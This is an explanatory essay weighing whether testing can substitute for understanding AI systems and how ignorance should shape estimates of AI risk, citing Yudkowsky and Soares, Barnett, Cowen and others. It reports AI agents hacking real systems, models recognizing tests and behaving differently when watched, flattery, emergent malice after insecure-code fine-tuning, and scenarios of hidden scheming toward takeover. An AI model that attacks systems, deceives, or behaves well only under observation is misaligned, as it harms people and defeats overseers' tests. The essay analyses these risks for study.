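Nobody has a good theory of data yet. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works in the field and likes Simon's proposal, says the closest thing is the single-index model, which assumes that the answer depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. For example, the price of a house might depend on a hundred measurements, but only through a single overall score. Theorists can calculate how hard it is for a network to discover the right weights. Text is not that simple. In the researcher's example,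 writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no clear way to calculate this from the loss functions for the three tasks.

### Will AI get there first?

Simon and colleagues think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect human experts to stay involved for some time. They add that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand themselves, whether humans or AI discover it.

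Their forecast looked safer in April than it does now. In May, an OpenAI model solved a prominent open problem in geometry on its own. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* notes that mathematics suits such models because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. In statistics, which is closer to learning theory, GPT-5.6 Sol disproved a 30-year-old conjecture by finding the right way to connect known methods, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

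However, much of deep learning theory hasn't yet been reduced to precise problems. Simon and colleagues' open questions include what a "feature" is and what it means for two networks to have learned similar things. An AI that can prove almost any well-posed theorem would still need someone, possibly another AI, to formulate the right one.

AI has already helped write at least one candidate for a general theory. In *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks*, Wang (2026) used Codex and ChatGPT as "scientific agents" and presented one system of equations meant to connect separate fields of research and reconcile their conflicting findings. Accounting for known results is a fairly weak test, because a theorist can keep adjusting a theory until it fits them. Predicting the scaling exponents before they are measured would be a much stronger test.

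### Would it predict a stronger model's goals?

A complete version of learning mechanics would probably predict a stronger model's loss much better than its goals. *Learning mechanics*, the announcement by Simon's company, Imbue, says that no framework yet explains why training works or what the resulting networks will do. The proposed theory is mainly about why training works. *Quick Paper Review* says the theory offers "no hope" of understanding the algorithms in any particular network. Simon and colleagues leave those algorithms to interpretability, and a model's goals to psychology.

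Simon and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty themselves. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs by the pixels of a photograph, which they say is why people invented deep learning. Deception is much harder to define than a cat, and a mathematical theory can't predict whether a model will deceive people unless someone first expresses deception in terms the theory can use.

A theory that predicts a model's loss could still miss how the model behaves. In the insecure-code experiments, a theorist might perfectly predict the loss of both the original insecure-code model and the teaching version without learning that only the original would recommend poisoning a husband. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* draws a similar contrast in physics, where almost anything behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the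 details of that piece.

The evidence that networks end up alike offers more hope. Researchers found persona features in GPT-4o and similar ones in four open models. If a theory could predict which features any network trained on human writing will learn, developers would know before building a stronger model that it would contain a villain persona. They would still have to find out whether post-training activated it. It also isn't clear how alike networks are. Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

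Learning mechanics may therefore do more for safety by improving interpretability tools. These tools rest on assumptions, for instance that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope to work out when such assumptions hold. Developers could then predict whether their current interpretability methods are likely to work on a new model, instead of having to build it to find out.

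## Whether testing can replace knowledge of mechanism

Engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Many people in AI expect this to work for neural networks too, even if no one can explain what goes on inside them.

### Learning from failures

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this argument in their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Cars, planes and electricity became much safer because people kept releasing new versions and fixing the problems that showed up in use. They think language models have improved in the same way. OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone first finding a general solution to alignment.

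In a comment quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun says he expects AI to become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet in 1960, put a thousand people in it and send it across the ocean untested. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning.

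He takes the same view of this year's incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Poor containment was also part of the problem in the AI Security Institute's hacking test, but nobody had asked those agents to attack real people.

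The airliner is also an odd example of progress without theory. LeCun himself says that explaining how engineers made turbojets safe would take very complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics. The engineers tested the engines, but they also knew what each part was for, so they could learn a lot from a failed test.

Yudkowsky and Soares build on this point in *Will there be warning shots?*, another online supplement to their book. In January 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers found a probable cause, which was that a door had rubbed the insulation off a wire close to a leaky cooling line. They also worked out why the fire was so deadly. The cabin held pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew had to release the pressure before opening the hatch, using controls that were behind the fire. The new spacecraft worked on 15 of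 the next 16 missions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI company retrains its model until the bad behavior becomes rare. They compare today's developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but couldn't tell which substance was the poison. Researchers have traced some faults quite far, such as Claude's habit of answering English questions in Russian, so Yudkowsky and Soares went too far when they wrote in August 2025 that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of what goes wrong inside an AI's mind. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for its models' attacks on real systems, the failure that most needed explaining.

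Retraining usually improves a faulty model, and users may not care why. But the company doesn't learn whether the fault is gone or has only become too rare for its tests to catch.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a company tries a model on n prompts, picked at random from the kind it will meet in use, and the model handles them all correctly. If the model fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of such a clean record is

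(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has probability p of failing each test, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A company whose system passes 10,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

The calculation assumes that the company tests one finished model. If the company instead keeps retraining until some version passes, a bad model is more likely to get through. A model that fails once in 3,000 uses has less than a 4% chance of passing 10,000 tests. But if the company makes 50 versions with that same failure rate and gives each a fresh set of 10,000 tests, there is an 84% chance that at least one will pass.

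Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a program just met this requirement, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

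Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. But the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would take about 340,000 years. Each repair takes longer to reach than the one before because common bugs appear earlier than rare ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

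Language models are in one way easier to test than flight computers, because a chatbot company can run many conversations at once. A flight computer takes about ten inputs a second, and a realistic test lasts as long as the flight. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in a billion conversations, the company would need to run 3 billion test conversations without a failure, which would take about five weeks at a thousand a second. This would be much harder for agents that work on one task for a day or more.

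The company would also need a grader for 3 billion conversations, and the bound would cover only the failures that the grader detects. For example, GPT-4o's flattering answers scored well on OpenAI's tests partly because users' approval was one of the measures.

Distribution shift is a bigger problem, because more tests of the same kind don't fix it. Say a model always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts the tests are drawn from. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will include none of these requests, so the model will probably pass them all. If such requests later rise to 1% of use, the model will fail 10 million times in a billion uses. The bound of 0.03% was correct only for the mix of prompts the company sampled.

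Some people hope to get around all this by having several AIs check one another, but how much that helps depends on whether their failures are independent. If three programs vote and each fails independently once in a million inputs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of the same program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Failures are even less likely to be independent among copies of one AI model, which have the same parameters, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

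Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by testing alone. Planes can still be safe and software can still be reliable, but people who want more assurance than testing gives have to extrapolate or reason about how the program works, for example by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Programmers who can read their code at least have a starting point for that reasoning.

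### One try

Testing and repair also work only if people survive the failures and can still fix the system. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't be true of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, which expands on their book's tenth chapter, they divide AI development into a period Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period After, when it is capable of both. Developers can test their methods only on the weaker AI, but the methods have to work on the first try with the stronger one.

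Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to testing a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. You could try to fool an AI into thinking it had real power, but they reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this differs from one that builds a real escape route and understands it in detail. To apply the result to the stronger AI, you would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and you couldn't test that theory beforehand either.

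Barnett and colleagues don't think there will be a sharp line between AIs that can't take over the world and AIs that can. They expect AIs to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They compare this to genetically engineering smarter people over many generations. The last generation might be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had plenty of chances by then to notice problems and change course.

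In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher extends the story of Bob. The researcher argues that there will be many Bobs, who start as interns and move up to running a team, then perhaps a town and a province. For disaster to come without warning, they would all have to hide their real intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. An early Bob might also have to wait so that a later one could seize power. The researcher instead expects failures "growing in magnitude". People might explain those failures away, but they would then have missed many chances to prevent disaster.

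Others in the same discussion answered that even if progress is gradual, monitoring can't be truly tested on an AI that can take over until such an AI exists. Developers might catch scheming in nine generations of models and improve their monitoring each time, but if it fails on the first AI that can take over, nobody will be able to improve it and try again. One commenter also thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to give itself away early, since that would be a stupid strategy.

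Another participant accepted that the two periods differ but asked why the difference should matter so much. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who claims that a safety method will stop working has to give a reason specific to the method and the new conditions, beyond the fact that the conditions are new.

Suppose a safety method has a 95% chance of still working each time developers move to a stronger model. Over ten moves, the chance that it never fails is 60%. If developers can repair any failure in the first nine moves, though, their main concern is the 5% risk on the tenth. Barnett's side thinks developers can roughly estimate the risk on the last move from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the last move is different in kind, because an AI with a real chance of winning has a reason to try, which earlier models lacked. Gradual progress weakens their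 argument by giving developers more chances to measure how well their methods carry over, but it doesn't give them a measurement for the last move.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests increasing AI capability in small steps. AIs about as capable as people would build slightly more capable successors that they could still trust, and might invent better alignment methods along the way. This could work if the first AIs are trustworthy, but people would still have to establish that they are.

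### Does the pessimistic theory predict anything?

Barnett and his co-authors also object that no evidence could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory wrong. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that didn't come up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior is weak evidence about motives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everybody.

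The cookies are reassuring because we already know a great deal about colleagues. Whether we know enough about AI to draw the same reassurance is in dispute. S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, adds that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying yet. If one model in ten has hidden bad goals, and nine-tenths of those would behave well until they had a real chance of success, then seeing a model behave well lowers the probability that it has bad goals only from 10% to about 9%. This is a coherent reason to give today's good behavior little weight, but it also means that such behavior can't support the pessimistic theory, which needs other support. Lawfare reasonably calls the book's central thesis unproven, and lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among the questions it leaves open.

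A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* who shares the book's worries named two results, either of which would at least partly change their mind. One was for current models to almost never lie in their reasoning, delete users' code or show similar problems in safety tests. The other was full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The commenter argued that developers should be able to control the easy cases before asking anyone to trust them with the hard ones. A second commenter warned that researchers who concentrate on driving a measured rate to zero can easily mistake a better score for a safer model.

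Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream, something nobody would have predicted. Barnett and his co-authors are more optimistic. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, and that "You do get what you train for", because gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly, while natural selection can act only on genes. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Chatbots mostly behave as their developers intend, but the models fine-tuned on insecure code also became malicious on subjects that their training examples never mentioned.

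### When a model recognizes the test

Bob behaves well partly because he knows people are watching. A language model may also detect that it is being watched, and then its test results can mislead people. This can happen with today's models and doesn't require superintelligence.

Amodei considers behavior an unreliable guide to deception, and he argues that this makes it hard to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Without a way to catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, he writes, people have only theoretical arguments, which some find thoroughly compelling and others find laughable.

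The internal readings in Mythos 5.2's system card suggest that the model often thought it was being tested. It is less clear whether this belief improves behavior. It apparently did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, although suppressing part of a model could also have other effects. But Mythos 5 attacked even when it had more reason to think the target was real, so a model that behaves badly in a test doesn't necessarily do so because it thinks nothing is at stake.

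A clean record is much weaker evidence if the model recognized most of the tests. If a model recognizes 9,900 of 10,000 tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise, only the other 100 tests are evidence about its ordinary behavior. If it passes them too, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, a hundred times higher than the company thinks. But the results put no upper bound on its failure rate if it recognizes every test.

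Developers can make tests harder to recognize, for instance by basing them on real conversations. But they can't tell from behavior alone whether they have succeeded, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The researchers in the Sonnet experiment learned more from their test because they could look inside the model and knew a little about what was happening there.

### What understanding would add

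Knowing a mechanism is useful mainly because the knowledge can apply to cases nobody has tried. Testing a program on the numbers 1 to 100 will never reveal a line that returns zero for inputs above 500, but reading the code will. Amodei hopes for something similar with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers have forbidden. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. If they could see what a model knows and how its refusals work, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also thinks better interpretability could set limits on a model's possible errors, which would make AI usable where even a few mistakes do serious harm.

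Knowledge of mechanism has to be at the right level to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics applies to every atom in it but doesn't help anyone understand what the gears do. Similarly, developers can know the rules of gradient descent and every parameter in a model without knowing whether it will deceive them.

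A good theory can fail under new conditions too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newton's physics made very accurate predictions about a huge range of things, but would fail if used to send a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Before relativity, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They mean this as a warning against trusting evidence from weaker AIs, but it also counts against relying on theory. Developers who thought they understood a superintelligence could be as wrong as Newton's followers would have been, so they would still want tests. The example also doesn't make clear how much understanding would be enough.

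*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, stating that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". The claim that it isn't necessary is plausible for failures that people can recognize, that happen often enough to show up in tests and that do limited damage. Trials of new drugs work on much the same basis. The claim is much less plausible for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because its test results may not show how it behaves in use.

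The other half of the claim, that understanding a system is not enough to make it safe, is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Volkswagen's engineers knew how their emissions software worked, and the cars polluted anyway. A company that found a deceptive tendency inside its model would still have to remove it without teaching the model to hide it better, and might have to keep a profitable product off the market while it tried.

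## Whether ignorance should raise or lower concern about AI risk

Some people worry about AI because nobody understands it, while others say nobody understands it well enough to predict a catastrophe. The two groups may be talking about different things.

People can be ignorant of how a system works or of what it will do, and only the second kind of ignorance bears directly on how likely a disaster is. Surgeons could predict what ether would do to a patient without knowing how it worked, while physicists understand every force on a tumbling die and still can't predict which face will land up. A long record can make up for much of what developers don't know about an everyday chatbot, but an AI far more capable than any yet built has no record. People can judge it only from trends, arguments and whatever they know about how such systems work, so not understanding how it works makes it harder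 to predict what it will do.

### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from this kind of ignorance in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what changes would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also suspected that people who discuss the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a changed world would hold together.

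Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied the same month in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. At the time, Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tested three possible versions on another uncertain situation, a hypothetical 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

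The first version appeals to base rates. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none has killed everyone, so the extinction rate is about zero. Alexander answered that a more intelligent species has followed an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the earlier one always disappeared, so the rate is about 100%. The biology is doubtful, since some of those species may have evolved into the next. But the example still illustrates his point that the answer depends on the choice of list, and that Cowen hadn't argued for either one.

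Another version of the argument counts possible outcomes, which is a mistake because they aren't equally likely or equally specific. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us or colonize Venus, but if someone lists a hundred such outcomes and extinction is only one of them, its probability isn't therefore 1%. A pessimist could use the same method by listing a hundred ways for the aliens to kill us.

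Alexander's last version treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true. He compared it to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway. He said Alexander had also ignored competition with China and the idea that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more progress, and hadn't considered Knightian uncertainty. That term, named after the economist Frank Knight, refers to situations in which nobody can work out the odds, unlike risks with known odds, such as roulette.

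Read this way, Cowen's argument is mainly about what to do. His essay takes up the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the long period of stability most Americans grew up in is ending whatever they decide, so refusing to board isn't an option. He still supports alignment research and has funded some of it. In a 2026 column for The Free Press, he took the same view of AI's momentum, writing that "not much" could stop AI or slow it down significantly.

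Alexander is right about the probabilities. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", but radical agnosticism doesn't support that any more than it supports 33%. If nobody can stop AI, that is a reason to give up on stopping it, but not to think it is safe or to neglect precautions. Congress could require boiler tests in 1852 even though nobody was going to stop the steamboats.

Cowen's suspicion of elaborate arguments is harder to dismiss. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he quoted Pinker's complaint that worriers build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions, and said his own view was not far from Pinker's. If a disaster requires ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the disaster has an 11% chance. But if there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. Whether a long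 argument should reassure us depends on whether its parts are all required for disaster or are separate routes to it.

Alexander and Pinker are still arguing about AI risk. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander's estimates of the risk have ranged from one in five to one in three. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last, and that although progress will level off eventually, there is no compelling reason to expect this just below human ability. His argument relies on that trend as well as on our ignorance of where the ceiling is, which by itself isn't evidence that the ceiling is either high or low.

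### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a company produces a careful argument that its new AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number assumes the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

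Say the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The company could refine its argument until it gave one in a billion and the total would hardly change.

The 1% and 5% in this example are guesses, but there is some evidence about how often experts make mistakes. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord's group puts the chance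 of a slip in a single simple calculation at around one in a thousand, which is vastly larger.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate for deep learning. Most people who used batch normalization accepted a mistaken explanation of it for about three years, and the standard reading of learning theory led to bad advice about network size. These are famous mistakes, so they aren't a fair sample for estimating the error rate. But if the chance of a flaw is 10%, the risk in the example rises to about 1 in 200.

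A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But two arguments based on similar tests of the same model probably aren't independent, just as the 27 versions of one program tended to fail on the same inputs.

This formula matters most for claims that the risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a flawed argument might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. They add that the effect is symmetric, so the same doubt lowers an extremely high estimate.

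### A margin and a spread

A simple model shows how ignorance can either raise or lower concern. Engineers think of safety as a margin. A boiler's margin, for example, is the strength of its wall minus the stress on it, and the boiler fails if the margin falls below zero. Suppose an AI system also has a safety margin, and that someone's uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. The estimated risk of failure is the area under the curve below zero.

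| Mean margin | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 (optimist) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 42.1% |
| m = −2 (pessimist) | 97.7% | 84.1% | 57.9% |

If the optimist becomes less certain and the spread doubles from 1 to 2, their estimate of the risk rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. The same doubling lowers the pessimist's estimate from 97.7% to 84.1%. With enough uncertainty, both estimates end up near 50%, the probability Alexander would give to a meaningless statement such as "bloxors are greeblic".

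This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure an AI's safety margin or whether a bell curve describes it. The 50% also assumes a single margin. Suppose there are two independent margins, and nobody knows anything about either. The risk is 75% if safety requires both to be positive, and 25% if a catastrophe requires both to be negative. So even complete ignorance doesn't give a neutral answer, and people still have to argue about whether safety or disaster requires several things to happen together.

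Another assumption of the model is that greater ignorance widens the spread without moving the mean. That is reasonable for an onlooker, whose ignorance doesn't make a bridge weaker. But the designer's ignorance can make it weaker or stronger. Roebling had no theory of wind-driven twisting and left a large safety margin. The designer of Tacoma Narrows left little margin because he trusted his calculations.

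### Does ignorance rule out confident predictions of doom?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands what is going on inside AIs, but they are very confident that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. An opponent can ask how they know this about systems that nobody understands.

They can reply that an outcome may be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur who plays chess against the world champion can't predict the champion's moves, but can predict the result. Nobody can follow the molecules in an ice cube dropped into hot water, yet everyone knows that it will melt. That any detailed story about how an AI might take over is unlikely isn't a strong objection, because any particular sequence of moves in the chess game is unlikely too.

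But people are sure about the chess game because they know the champion is trying to beat the amateur, and they have seen champions play. They are sure about the ice because they have thermodynamics and long experience. With superintelligence, people mainly disagree about whether it would work against us. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, because training doesn't let developers choose an AI's goals precisely, and few of the goals it might end up with would allow people to survive.

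That argument uses ignorance as a premise. A person who has no idea how to aim will probably miss a small target, and onlookers can predict this without knowing where the arrow will land. The argument works if the target is small and the aim is that bad. However, developers have some know-how, and the persona research suggests that a model's goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. The insecure-code experiments show that the aim can still be far off. The size of the target and the quality of the aim therefore both remain uncertain, and there is also the complaint that the pessimists' theory can't be tested in advance.

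Doubt about such predictions weakens confidence in them more than it weakens the case for concern. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe and has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it is unsound. Ord's formula then gives a total risk of 72%. If the argument had only a 10% chance of being sound, the total would still be 19%.

The poor record of earlier doomsayers is another reason for doubt. Bailey (2023), in *DON'T 'PAUSE' A.I. RESEARCH*, recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at "about three to one against survival" for humanity by the end of the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich's forecast was a fair test, and it failed. Russell's is weaker evidence, because if he had been right there might have been nobody left to notice. For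 the same reason, the failure of every past forecast of human extinction is little evidence that the forecasters were bad.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to both high and low estimates of the risk. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers," is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment.

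Those judgments vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A good track record doesn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But under a standard scoring rule, the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better. AI forecasters have the same problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional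 questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

Better statistics can't replace the missing evidence. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that averages mislead when plausible values span several orders of magnitude. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The average is 10.1%, but there is an even chance that the true risk is far lower. Someone making a single decision that affects everybody should still use the average, because the 20% case accounts for nearly all the danger.

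People also repeat the numbers without their caveats. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that the public expects an expert's probability to come from an established procedure, as a rain forecast does. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the figure was a guess.

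Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating any of these figures as a measurement. But they don't show that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing is also making a choice under uncertainty. The disagreement is then about what should happen when nobody has a reliable estimate.

### Burden of proof and the value of waiting

Cowen puts the burden of proof on people worried about AI risk. According to the summary of his 2023 interview in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, they need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* reports that he also challenged them in that interview to produce a mathematical model. More recently he has asked for predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive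 a downtick in A.I.*, replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so market prices are a poor test of that belief.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Drug law puts the burden on the drug company instead, which is why Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without proving that it was harmful. But a drug company at least knows what evidence it has to provide. People haven't agreed on what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe, or dangerous, before anyone builds it, so whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose.

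In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) has more sympathy for strict standards than most people who share her worries. She expects looser standards to lead to vaccine bans sooner than to thoughtful AI rules. But strict standards are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and the first report of the UN's climate panel came 94 years later. She thinks such standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, though she hopes a scientific consensus can form quickly enough.

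Waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who expects things to go well. Suppose a new system has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of doing permanent harm of 1,000. Releasing it now has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45. If a year's delay loses 10 but shows for certain whether the system is safe, waiting has an expected value of 95 − 10, or 85, because the developers can cancel a dangerous release. Waiting is still better without certainty if they would catch more than one in five dangerous systems and never reject a safe one.

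If the developers could undo most of the damage, reducing the loss from a failure to only 100, releasing now would be worth 90, and they should release and fix whatever breaks. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether there is only one try. If nobody learns anything during the delay, it is wasted, and waiting is worth 35 instead of 45.

Cowen thinks people learn about safety mostly by building. Emergent misalignment supports his view, because nobody could have discovered it before there were capable language models to retrain. But those models now exist, and researchers can keep studying them without anyone training a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers understood only a fraction of what Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing, and could have kept working on it for years.

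His other objection is that rivals may not wait, a point he returned to in March 2026 in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column for The Free Press. If one company waits while another releases a similar system, the delay hurts the first company and everyone faces the danger anyway. To be worthwhile, a delay would then have to cover all the leading developers, and probably more than one country.
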